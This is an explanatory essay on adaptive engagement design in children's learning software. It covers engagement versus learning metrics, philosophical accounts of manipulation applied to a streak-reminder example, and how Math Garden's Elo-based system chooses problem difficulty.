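# Adaptive Engagement Design and Manipulation in Children's Educational Technology

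## How learning software adapts to a child

Educational technology, or edtech, is the software and hardware that companies sell or give to schools and families for teaching and learning. Much of it is adaptive, meaning that it estimates what a learner can do and uses that estimate to choose the next task, hint or reward. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) begins its history of adaptive learning in 1969, with drill programs that followed hand-written rules, such as slowing the presentation by a fifth whenever accuracy dropped below 70%. Newer products use statistical models and, increasingly, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

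Learning software can use the same technique to choose a suitable arithmetic problem for a seven-year-old, a prize that keeps the child playing, or the time when a reminder is most likely to bring the child back. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about when this kind of engagement design becomes manipulation. The disagreement involves how the software works, who buys it, and what children of different ages understand.

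### The adaptive loop

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial in ten Taipei high schools, where students learned Python programming on a platform that combined a chatbot tutor with an algorithm for choosing practice problems. The platform logs every chat message, code edit and submission. An LLM uses this log to estimate how many serious attempts the student needed and how good the conversation with the tutor was. The algorithm then updates its estimates of the student's starting performance, highest achievable performance and speed of improvement. It keeps many candidate combinations of these three numbers and gives more weight to the ones that fit the latest evidence. Next, it simulates many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, selects the sequence with the best predicted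 performance, and assigns only the first problem in it. After the student works on that problem, the process repeats with the new log data.

Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, but the study randomly assigned them either problems chosen by the algorithm or problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. The analysis included 770 of the program's 1,047 students. Those with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI help. Chung and colleagues note that, by some estimates, this is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. The students were teenagers working toward a government-backed certificate, so the result is weak evidence of how the same algorithm would affect a nine-year-old.

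Many systems run only part of this cycle. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of LLM tutors and found an explicit estimate of the learner in 20. In 14 of those, the estimate affected what the tutor did next. A system can also adapt quickly with almost no model of the learner. Commercial game developers showed this in the 1990s and 2000s with dynamic difficulty adjustment, which raises or lowers the challenge within seconds as a player succeeds or fails. It was meant to keep players absorbed, and Tripathi and Kapralos warn that a teaching system designed the same way can be responsive without teaching anything that lasts.

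Designers can apply the loop to difficulty, rewards and prompts to return. Difficulty covers which problem comes next and how much help comes with it (the methods for computing it are described under adaptive maths practice, below). Rewards are the points, stickers, badges and virtual prizes that follow an action, and designers can vary their size, timing and conditions. For instance, the language-learning company Duolingo raised the points for lessons on its main course relative to other activities and measured a gain of about 1.8 million minutes a day. Prompts are notifications or emails that reach the learner outside the product. According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, Duolingo used records of which notifications people had opened to choose which message to send and when. Daily active users rose by 0.5%, and the retention of new users (the share who come back after a given time) rose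 by over 2%.

### What the software aims at

The measure that a system maximises is a better guide to the purpose of its adjustments than which of these it adjusts. A company can lower the difficulty to keep a child playing, or use points to steer a child toward harder work. Many newer adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that score highest on a measure its designers chose. Tripathi and Kapralos point out that if this measure is accuracy, the software may settle on near-identical problems that a child can answer by remembering the pattern, or on hints so generous that the child fails without them. If it is time on task, the software may favour easy, entertaining content over content that teaches.

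Measures of use include minutes, return rate and purchases. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) report a two-week trial of an algorithm with a target of this kind on Freadom, an Indian app that offers short illustrated English stories to children aged 3 to 12. The algorithm ranked stories by each child's predicted engagement. A finished story counted as 1, an abandoned one as 0.5, and a click on the description as 0.3. The comparison group saw stories chosen by human editors. Personalisation raised engagement by 60% in its own section of the app and by about 14% across the whole app, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error. The trial included only children who had already interacted with at least sixty stories and, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, did not measure learning. The company assumed that more reading on the app helps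 children reach their goals. That is a reasonable guess for a reading app, but the algorithm had no way to detect whether it was wrong.

Measures of learning show what a child can do without the software's help. A delayed test checks whether knowledge has lasted, and a transfer test checks whether the child can use it on new problems. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 American middle-school students a test one week after practice, covering both practised and unpractised material. Some students had worked under a mastery rule, which required them to show command of an exercise before moving on. More of these students reached three correct answers in a row, which would look like a clear success to a company tracking only that in-app figure, but the rule alone did not improve scores a week later. The most encouraging delayed results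 came from combining the rule with an AI tutor, though even those gains were marginally significant and mostly on practised material.

Tests like this are rare. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in real students, and only one of those met their standard for testing transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others were not meant to show that students learn, so the low count does not mean they failed. Some studies outside LLM tutoring have followed younger children over longer gaps. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes a study of 810 pupils in grades 3 and 4 who took a follow-up test on multiplication and division three months later.

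The shortage is partly due to how companies improve their products. In an A/B test, a company splits its users into groups, shows one group the current version and another a changed version, and compares the groups on measures it has picked. If the changed version does better, the company gives it to everyone.

These experiments are easy to run, and they favour measures that change quickly. In a post about its experiments, Duolingo describes running a few hundred at a time, on details as small as how many tears its owl mascot sheds in emails sent after a missed lesson. Khan Academy, an American non-profit with a free practice site, ran over 40 in five months on its AI tutor Khanmigo. Most lasted a week or two, which is too short for an end-of-year exam to be a useful measure.

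Companies therefore look for a stand-in for learning, and Duolingo's *Time spent learning well* describes the company's search for one. Duolingo first counted sessions, which favoured people who repeated short, easy lessons. It then counted minutes, aiming to get more learners to at least 15 a day. It now counts minutes on the main course in full and minutes on other activities at half. Each revision probably made the number a better measure of learning, but it is still a weighted count of time, and a learner who needs twenty minutes for a lesson adds twice as much to it as one who needs ten. Improving one measure of use can also worsen another. When Duolingo showed an advertisement for its paid plan to people who tried to start a lesson offline, sign-ups rose but retention fell, and the company ended the experiment.

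Khan Academy's results show how much use and learning can diverge in one product. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) uses two primary measures: whether a student gets the next item right without help, and whether the student reasons with the tutor instead of asking for the answer. It treats the number of turns in a conversation as secondary. Replacing the model that checks the maths raised correctness on the next item by about 3% and active reasoning by about 19%, while conversations became about 4% shorter. Another change cut the guidance that the maths checker passed to the tutor. Turns rose by about 8% and active reasoning fell by 18%, apparently because the tutor stopped giving away answers and students kept asking for them. If Khan Academy had ranked the changes by conversation length, it would have preferred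 the second. Correctness on the next item is still a short-term measure, since that item comes from the same exercise in the same sitting.

Engagement can still help children learn. In Taipei, the gains seem to have come through greater engagement. In a two-year school trial of the Khanmigo tutor, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that 96% of students tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. They conclude that getting students to use the tutor is the main obstacle. That result gives designers a legitimate reason to add rewards and reminders. The problem arises when a company stops checking what the extra use achieves. Langreo (2026), in *Students’ Tech Engagement Doesn’t Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn*, reports that the American Psychological Association advises against conflating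 engagement with benefits for learning.

### Who chooses, who pays and who uses

Unlike users of most consumer software, children can seldom stop using learning software they dislike. In the school market, a district or school chooses and pays for the product, a teacher assigns the work, and the pupil does it. Even the teacher may have little influence. eSchool News' *We need to start giving agency to educators instead of edtech vendors* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that 38% of American teachers say they are consulted on purchases, although more than 60% think the decision should be mainly theirs. NEPC's *What We Need to Know About EdTech, Data, and Privacy* (2025), an essay by a critic of the industry, adds that some districts require particular products whether teachers like them or not, and that children cannot legally consent to the data collection involved.

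Under this arrangement, minutes in a classroom may reflect the timetable more than the product's appeal. Khan Academy's primary measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to motivated students using the site by choice, since teachers require pupils to use it in term time. Low use is also a commercial problem. In *Beyond the Screen Time Debate* (2026), Digital Promise attributes the 65% of edtech licences that go unused to uncoordinated purchasing. A vendor facing renewal has good reason to show a district that pupils use its product, even if it sells nothing to the pupils themselves.

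At home, a parent usually pays for the product, and either the parent or the child chooses it. Many products are freemium, meaning they are free to use but sell upgrades inside. The child sees the offer but the parent pays, so a sale may depend on the child asking. Other tactics don't involve the child at all. The company behind the learning program ABCmouse renewed subscriptions automatically and charged families without their consent, and it paid $10 million after the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against it. The home and school markets also overlap. Freadom reaches some children through schools that recommend it and others through the app store, and it has a paid version with extra features.

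### Manipulative design and the age of the child

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they did not intend. Many writers now prefer "deceptive design" or "manipulative design", and the meaning has widened. *Mind the Dark* (Khan, Daud and Shahid, 2025) collects three definitions from the literature: a design that deceives users into unintended actions, one that works against their best interests, and one that benefits the designer at the expense of their welfare. A truthful reminder that brings a tired child back for a tenth session does not meet the first definition, because it deceives nobody, but it might meet the other two. The next section covers philosophers' attempts to say what unites such cases. Here, manipulative design means features that steer users by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting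 their weaknesses.

Whether a feature exploits a weakness depends on who is using it. The marketing scholar Deborah Roedder John divided children's development as consumers into a perceptual stage (roughly ages 3 to 7), an analytical stage (7 to 11) and a reflective stage (11 to 16). In the perceptual stage, children rely largely on what they can see and hear. They don't reason well about a seller's intentions until the reflective stage. The boundaries are loose, and *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* cites newer work suggesting that children are well past the perceptual stage by kindergarten.

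Most research on persuasive intent concerns advertising, much of it for food, so it applies only indirectly to learning software. *Screen Time, Unhealthy Eating Behaviors, and Associated Health Risks in Children*, a 2026 review, concludes that younger children have a limited ability to recognise persuasion, and that adolescents may be more open to peer influence, social comparison and emotional appeals. It also concludes that personalised messages inside entertainment are harder to identify than television advertisements. *Digital food advertising exposure and perceptions among school-age children* reports consistent findings from interviews in Kazakhstan, in which all the 7- to 10-year-olds described food advertisements as entertaining and only a few said that the makers wanted them to buy things. Children presumably find it no easier to recognise persuasion when a character they already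 like offers an upgrade in the middle of a maths game.

Many children get their own phone between the ages of 10 and 12. They know that some screens are designed to trick them, but they tend to look for the wrong signs. In *If They Have No Choice, They’ll Accept!*, Schäfer, Sahabi and colleagues (2025) asked 45 children aged 10 to 12 and 37 adolescents aged 16 to 18 at a German school to redraw fair dialogs so that more people would accept. The children drew threats and punishments, while the adolescents drew the subtler tricks that real apps use. Both groups then ranked a countdown timer as the most effective of nine designs. Many adolescents mentioned the time pressure, while all but one of the children who explained their choice wrote only about the reward on offer. The dialog did mention a reward, so the comparison is imperfect, but a child who does not notice the timer is unlikely to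 allow for the pressure it creates.

Self-control is separate from understanding, and it continues to develop through adolescence. Khan and colleagues suggest that children who find it hard to delay gratification, that is, to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later, will fall for such designs more often. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Khan and colleagues tested an appeal to sympathy, the closest this evidence comes to the question of attachment to characters. They showed 147 pupils in grades 3 to 7 at a private school in Lahore a pop-up from a game in which a caged dragon weeps until the player buys gems with real money. Fifty-four said they would pay. The share was highest in grade 4, at 16 of 27, and lowest in grade 7, at 5 of 23, with no steady decline in between. A limited-time discount of 92% on another dragon attracted 37 pupils. After a short lecture on dark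 patterns, only 6 still said they would free the weeping dragon. The pupils answered in class, with no money at stake and the lecture fresh in their minds, so the drop may reflect knowledge of the expected answer more than resistance to the appeal. Schäfer and colleagues found that 10- to 12-year-olds mostly regarded guilt-inducing wording as impolite and ranked it well below the timer. Children of that age may respond differently to a written reproach than to a crying animal.

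Adolescents can often recognize advertising by their mid-teens, and this ability may come earlier. *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content* found that younger adolescents identified advertisements as well as older ones did. Recognizing an advertisement does not necessarily lead adolescents to resist it. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, full disclosure helped 15- to 18-year-olds see that a post was sponsored but did not change their attitudes or intention to buy.

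## When influencing a child counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what sets it apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) groups most theories by whether they define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

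Suppose a maths app sends a notification at 8:15 p.m. to the tablet of a seven-year-old girl who is already in bed. It shows the app's mascot, a cartoon fox, with wet eyes. The message says that he is sad and that her streak of 40 consecutive days using the app will reset unless she finishes a lesson tonight. She gets up and does the lesson. The warning about the streak is true, but the fox has no feelings. The software sent the notification then because she often responds at that hour, and nobody has told her this.

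### Four accounts of the bedtime reminder

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weakness may be one most people share, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, or specific to one person at one moment, such as a teenager's insecurity on a particular evening.

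The girl can see the notification, but not why it came at 8.15 or that the company chose the wet eyes for their effect. Because the test depends on what the target could easily find out, the same message can be covert for her but not for her mother. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar message from Uber, which reminded drivers trying to leave its app how close they were to an earnings goal. They describe this as exploiting the desire to keep making progress, but allow that such practices don't always manipulate, since many people understand what they are facing. A seven-year-old understands much less about persuasion than a working driver, so there is a stronger case for calling the message to her manipulative.

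The hidden-influence account has more trouble with guilt-tripping. Susser and colleagues regard open guilt-tripping as, strictly speaking, a failed attempt at manipulation, because the target has noticed it. On this view, a ten-year-old has not been manipulated if she knows exactly what the fox is for but does the lesson anyway because she feels bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people still call them manipulation.

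The definition in *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) can include that child. Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting, and defines manipulative action as the attempt to move a lever away from its ideal. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter to the decision. A person's strongest desire should be for what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things only as much as those things matter.

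The reminder affects all three. If the girl believes that the fox is sad, she believes something false, although many seven-year-olds would half know that they are pretending. If she thinks she ought to be asleep, the message tempts her to act against her own judgement. The clearest problem is with emotion. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will lead her to give his preference more weight than she should. The fox's wet eyes likewise lead the girl to give one more session on the app more weight than bedtime.

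The prospect of losing a streak is a form of pressure, which the 1996 paper covers less directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 version of the theory, the Mistake Account, in which pressure is manipulative when it works through weakness of will. An earlier statement of this theory, quoted in *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), explains the mistake as responding to an incentive as though it were much larger than it is. Getting out of bed to save a number on a screen looks like such a mistake. But the girl may value her streak the way another child values a sticker collection, and then it is harder to say what she has got wrong.

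In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. His 2025 definitions refer instead to influence that fails to respect this capacity, and he no longer expects one definition to cover every case. He does not think warning people of a loss is manipulative in itself, because they can still weigh it. He is more critical of banks that urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service, because the wording alarmed them and worked to their detriment. The streak warning resembles the banks' message, with the added problem that a tired child has a few hours at most to weigh it.

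In another of Sunstein's examples, a girl cries when her mother says she will miss the school play. Sincere tears would show her mother how much the play matters, but faking them would be manipulation. The fox's tears cannot be sincere, because nobody is sad. That alone does not make them wrong, since children's software is full of harmless fiction, and Sunstein sees nothing wrong in telling children that Santa Claus is coming. But the fox's tears give the girl using the software a false reason to feel responsible for someone.

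Under the fourth account, whether influence is manipulative depends on who benefits. Its nearest philosophical source is Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Barnhill uses ideals like Noggle's but adds that the person influenced must fall short of them in ways that are typically, or probably, against that person's self-interest. Applying this to the reminder requires facts about the product. The company gains an active user for the day and perhaps a renewed subscription. The girl gets a few minutes of practice but loses some sleep, and she may learn very little while half asleep.

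Sunstein objects that someone can be manipulated into buying a car and end up enjoying it. Self-interest alone is also too broad a test, since a company that sells an overpriced but honestly labeled workbook profits at the buyer's expense without manipulating anyone. Who gains is probably a better guide to how bad manipulation is than to whether it has occurred. Sunstein likewise argues that the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator's goals are selfish and the influence succeeds in bypassing deliberation. None of the four accounts requires significant harm, a condition the EU AI Act adds to separate banned manipulation from lawful persuasion.

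### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the company drops the fox and tells the girl and her parents that the number counts days, that it exists to bring her back, and that the reminder comes at 8.15 because she usually answers then. For Susser and colleagues, a person can take into account an influence she understands, so the disclosed streak is not manipulation if the girl actually understands the explanation, but telling only her parents would not be enough.

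Sunstein does not think disclosure is sufficient. A cinema that announced subliminal advertisements before a film would still wrong its audience by showing them. Noggle likewise points out that people can know someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions and still give in. This seems true of streaks, since a child who knows why an app displays a streak count may be just as unwilling to see it return to zero.

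Now suppose a charity runs the app, earns nothing from it, and keeps the fox because the girl is falling behind at school. The trick works and she catches up. If manipulation has to serve the influencer at the target's expense, this is not manipulation. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation if the trick is hidden, because they think it harms the way she makes decisions, whatever the outcome. A person secretly steered into good habits no longer understands why she acts as she does. They accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh this harm, but they expect such cases to be few.

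*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, disputes the link to autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by testing. Such testing would be hard with a seven-year-old, whose autonomy is still developing.

Noggle's answer depends on how the influence works. A vivid appeal that moves someone's feelings towards what the speaker sincerely considers appropriate is a kind of counselling, even if it offers no argument. Using a falsehood to bring about a good result is still manipulation, though it may be permissible when nothing else would work. Sunstein imagines an idealised parent who manipulates only for the target's good and never makes mistakes, and he sees no welfare objection to this. He adds that real manipulators are seldom so kind or so well informed. To justify manipulation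 on welfare grounds, even a charity would have to know that the girl needed the lesson more than the sleep.

In the last variation, nobody plans to make children feel guilty. The company gives its software twenty messages and sets it to keep whichever brings the most children back, which turns out to be the sad fox at bedtime. Susser and colleagues, Noggle, and Sunstein in 2015 all make intention part of the definition of manipulation. Taken strictly, their definitions imply that a child who got the message from a designer was manipulated but a child who got it from the algorithm was not, although both saw the same thing and felt the same way. Of Sunstein's later definitions, one does not mention intention, and another requires only an intention to affect thought or action, which a company has when it sets software to raise its return rate.

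The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to account for manipulation by machines, which may lack intentions. Theorists can drop the requirement of intention, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. Michael Klenk, for instance, defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them a reason to do what the influencer wants. Marcia Baron similarly argues that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about how.

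Klenk's idea of carelessness fits a company that judges its A/B tests only by whether people return and never checks whether its reminders upset children. Once an employee reads the test results and leaves the winning message running, the company is choosing to send that message and can no longer claim that nobody intended it.

### The difficulty with children

All of these theories assume that the person being influenced is an adult. Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to think through one's choices and, on reflection, endorse one's values as one's own. Sunstein complains that manipulators treat healthy adults like children, which leaves open how one may treat an actual child. His welfare argument rests on John Stuart Mill's view that people usually know their own interests best, and he limits the argument to adults who have the capacity to choose.

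A primary school teacher might praise a shy pupil's answer a little more than it deserves, turn tidying up into a race, and give out a sticker for each finished book until reading becomes a habit. She doesn't explain why, and the children could not easily work it out. Much of this influence is hidden, and little of it engages the children's reflective choice, yet few parents would want her to stop. Sunstein concedes that children have a weaker objection to manipulation and that parents manipulate them all the time, partly for the children's own good. He adds that autonomy and dignity still set limits, but he does not specify them.

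Noggle's account handles the teacher better because it judges influence by whether it moves someone towards or away from an ideal. When a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what to do, Noggle calls it therapy. A teacher who uses stickers to make reading attractive is likewise moving the child towards what the teacher considers ideal. The weakness of this account is that the influencer's own idea of the ideal sets the standard. The founder of a maths app who sincerely believes that daily practice matters more than bedtime passes the same test as the teacher. Noggle accepts this result for sincere advertisers and says that their conduct may be wrong for other reasons. Parents and regulators can't tell what the founder sincerely believes, so they need a different test.

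One reply is that a seven-year-old cannot yet run her own life, so adults may shape her in ways that leave her better able to do so later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up careers and improves her critical thinking. This reply explains why teaching a reluctant child to read is different from teaching her to want a paid upgrade.

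As a test of acceptable influence, though, it permits some manipulation and forbids some harmless influence. An adult who frightened a child into learning to read, with stories about what happens to children who can't, would give the child a lifetime of options but would still be manipulating her. A silly game that gets a toddler into a coat is acceptable, even though it does nothing for her later independence. For the bedtime reminder, the answer depends on whether the girl would keep practising without the streak, which is a question for the evidence on Duolingo.

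Another reply relies on endorsement by informed parents or teachers. Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulation, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique she can think of to help him quit. Inferred consent is a weaker justification when the inference is unreliable. A mother who tapped through the terms of service has not agreed to the app showing her child a weeping fox at 8.15. To endorse that message, she would need to have seen it and to know when and why it arrives.

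Even then, she is consenting to influence on her daughter rather than on herself. Sunstein rejects a similar argument in politics, because a majority's wish to manipulate people does not answer the objections of those manipulated. A parent has far more authority over a child than a majority has over a citizen, so a parent's approval counts for something. Seeking it also gives someone who knows the child a chance to turn the reminder off. But a father who fully understands the feature might leave it on because he wants his daughter's streak to beat her cousin's, and his approval would not make the message any kinder.

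A third reply would impose a duty of loyalty, requiring the company to put the learner's interests ahead of its own, much as a trustee must for a beneficiary. Noggle provides some support for this. He argues that friendships, and other relationships built on trust and a wish to promote the other person's interests, contain an implicit agreement not to manipulate, which strangers don't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan similarly holds that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship in which it happens. Sunstein observes that advertisers work under loose terms because everyone knows they are selling something. A company that presents its fox to children as a friend and to their parents as a tutor has asked for more trust than an advertiser gets, so it can hardly claim the same loose terms.

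A duty of loyalty also fails to rule out some manipulation. A piano teacher who charges nothing and cares only about her pupil's progress is still manipulating the girl if she says she would be heartbroken if the girl skipped a day's practice. The duty rules out reminders that serve sales at the child's expense, but not guilt used for the child's own good. It is still the most useful of these replies for judging a product. Evaluators can apply it by considering whether the company would give up some of its return rate for the sake of a child's sleep, and they don't have to decide how well a seven-year-old reasons.

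### Five questions about a feature

Barnhill suggests setting the definition aside and asking what makes people suspicious of a practice. Sunstein's checklist, adapted from her work, includes whether the influence is hidden, whether it plays on a weakness, and whether the situation calls for deliberation. For children's learning software, the accounts and replies lead to five questions.

1. What does the feature aim at? As with adaptive difficulty, the best guide is the measure the company judges it by. A reminder kept because children remember more multiplication a month later has a different aim from one kept because more children opened the app, even if the wording is identical.

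2. Can the child and the parent see it? The fox is visible to both. The choice of 8.15, and the test that selected the wet eyes, are visible to neither. A parent who can see how a feature works can object to it or switch it off, even when the child is too young to understand.

3. Which weakness does it use? The reminder draws on fear of loss and pity for a character, at an hour when self-control is low. Susser and colleagues distinguish nudges that exploit a weakness from those that try to correct one. A plain note at four in the afternoon that today's practice is still to do would correct forgetfulness and use little else.

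4. Who gains? A company may profit from a feature that helps children, so profit alone proves nothing. It is more revealing to ask what the company would do if it learned that lessons after eight o'clock taught children nothing but kept families subscribed.

5. How hard is it to stop? The effort, loss or bad feeling that a design attaches to stopping is its exit cost. Theories of manipulation as pressure concentrate on costs of this kind, which fall short of force but make refusal unpleasant. A streak's exit cost tends to rise with use, since a child with 40 days has more to lose than a child with four. The designer controls that cost. If the girl could do the missed lesson at breakfast and keep her count, she could go to sleep without losing anything.

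## Setting the difficulty: adaptive maths practice

Math Garden is a Dutch website where primary-school children practise arithmetic. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam launched it in 2008 to study how children's mathematical thinking develops, and its popularity led to a spin-off company, now Prowise Learn. The developers have published the method for choosing problems, so outsiders can see what the software is designed to do. According to *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025), the company's maths and language sites had about 160,000 problems at the start of 2024 and collected about a million answers a day.

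### How the software picks a problem

Math Garden rates children and problems on a single scale, with a method that Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Each problem plays the part of an opponent. The chance that a child beats it depends only on the gap between the child's ability and the problem's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Test designers know this formula as the Rasch model. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the problem gets easier for that child. To find a problem for a chosen success rate p, the software can turn the formula round:

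difficulty = ability − ln(p / (1 − p))

For a child with an ability of 0 and a target of 75%, p / (1 − p) is 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. The software therefore looks for a problem rated about −1.10.

After each answer, the software updates both ratings. It scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the chance of a correct answer it had predicted, and multiplies the result by a step size, K. It adds this amount to the child's ability and subtracts it from the problem's difficulty. As *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) explains, the ratings move in proportion to how unexpected the answer was. The table shows this for a child with an ability of 0 and an invented K of 0.1. The last column assumes that one answer does not affect the next.

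| Target success rate | Difficulty of the problem | Change in ability if right | Change in ability if wrong | Chance that the next two answers are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.41 | +0.040 | −0.060 | 16% |
| 75% | −1.10 | +0.025 | −0.075 | 6% |
| 90% | −2.20 | +0.010 | −0.090 | 1% |

At the 75% target, three right answers and one wrong one roughly cancel out, so a child's rating rises only if she does better than the software predicted. The problems' ratings change too, so nobody has to test all 160,000 problems on a sample of children beforehand.

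The real system also takes speed into account. A row of coins on the screen shrinks by one each second. A child who answers correctly earns the remaining coins, and a child who answers wrongly loses a fixed number. Answers that are both accurate and fast raise the child's rating.

A test designer would choose a success rate of 50%, because an answer gives the most information about ability when the outcome is hardest to predict. With a success rate of p, the information in one answer under the Rasch model is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.09 at 90%. Math Garden gives up some of this precision because, as Vermeiren and colleagues explain, developers of practice software consider 50% too low to keep children motivated. The usual target is 75% or more. Math Garden's designers say openly that they chose its difficulty partly to keep children practising.

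There is some sign that children practise willingly. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (Klinkenberg et al., 2011) reports that 3,648 children completed over 3.5 million problems in ten months, about a third of them outside school hours, though some of that third was presumably homework.

Children can also change the target themselves before each game of ten problems, choosing easy (90%), medium (75%, the default) or difficult (60%). They earn more coins on harder settings, which gives them a reason not to stay with easy work.

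### What a higher success rate does

Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety*, tested whether the target success rate matters. They divided 207 children in grades 3 to 6 into a control group and three groups that used the program for six weeks, each with a different preset rate. Because the software matched problems to ability, weak and strong pupils in the same group could expect to succeed about equally often.

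Maths anxiety fell by the same amount in every group, including the control group, so the drop can't be attributed to the program. Children's belief in their own competence improved only modestly. Performance improved in the three practice groups but not in the control group, and it improved more where the success rate was higher. Children with higher success rates, who were given easier problems, also attempted more of them, and Jansen and colleagues think this extra practice explains the larger improvement.

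This is the best evidence that a design choice made for motivation can also help learning. The study is small, though, with about fifty children per group if the groups were equal. The experiment set the success rate but not the amount of practice, so the explanation that extra practice produced the result is less certain than the result itself. Six weeks is too short to show whether children on the easiest setting would eventually stop improving because they rarely met hard problems.

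*How to Continue?* (2023), a later German trial, lends partial support. It randomly assigned 376 fifth-graders to use Math Garden or not. The Math Garden group used it for 20.7 weeks and came to think better of their ability in maths, but their anxiety did not fall. The more subtraction problems they practised, the more their subtraction improved. But students decided how much to practise, so the keener ones may have improved for other reasons too.

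In an experiment with 192 children, *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (2016) found that letting children choose their target success rate did not lead to more practice, better skills or more confidence, although they seemed to like having the choice.

*Three Strikes and Who is Out?* (Johansson, Savi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of records from the same site, covering more than 200,000 primary-school pupils, and found that children left about 31% of sessions early. In the addition game, a child who had just made one error was about six times as likely to quit as a child who had just answered correctly, and a child who had made two errors in a row was nearly fifteen times as likely. By the arithmetic in the table, two consecutive errors are sixteen times as common at a 60% target as at 90%. A company that wants longer sessions therefore has a reason to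 make the problems easier.

Children who had chosen the difficult setting were less likely to quit after a run of errors than those on the default, while those on the easy setting were more likely to quit. Johansson and colleagues suggest that children who expect some failures are less upset by them. But the children chose their own settings, so the difficult one may simply have attracted more resilient children.

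Children also differ greatly in how they respond to repeated errors. For the average child in a subgroup of frequent players, each further error in a row multiplied the odds of quitting by about 2.25. The multiplier was 1.53 for a child one standard deviation below the average and 3.28 for a child one standard deviation above it. A single target is unlikely to suit both of these children, and a system that used each child's multiplier could offer the child with the higher one an easier problem before she gave up.

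### The 85% rule and harder kinds of practice

Designers sometimes look for a scientifically correct success rate. The best-known candidate is 85%, which comes from a mathematical argument by Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*. They consider a learner that sorts ambiguous stimuli into two categories, such as clouds of dots drifting left or right. The learner perceives the true signal plus random noise. It learns by gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, adjusting itself in small steps that reduce its error rate. Each improvement reduces the noise a little.

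As the learner improves and the noise shrinks, the error rate barely changes on very easy trials, where the learner was already almost certain to be right, or on very hard ones, where the answer remains close to a coin toss. It falls most in between, when the signal equals one standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the learner gets about 84% of such trials right, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

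The figure depends on these assumptions. With two other plausible shapes of noise, the best rate becomes 82% or 75%. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of two neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots, but not on people. They note that the rule has not yet been extended to tasks with more than two possible answers, which include any sum where the child types in a number. They also point out that an ideal reasoner with a perfect memory would have no best difficulty level, because it would learn the same from a given set of problems in any order. The model does not account for learners getting bored or quitting, but keeping children from leaving was a main reason for Math Garden's target.

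The paper supports adapting difficulty more strongly than it supports any particular target success rate. If the difficulty stays fixed while the learner improves, the problems become too easy and learning becomes much slower. Software that raises the difficulty as the child improves avoids this, whether it aims for 75% or 85% correct answers.

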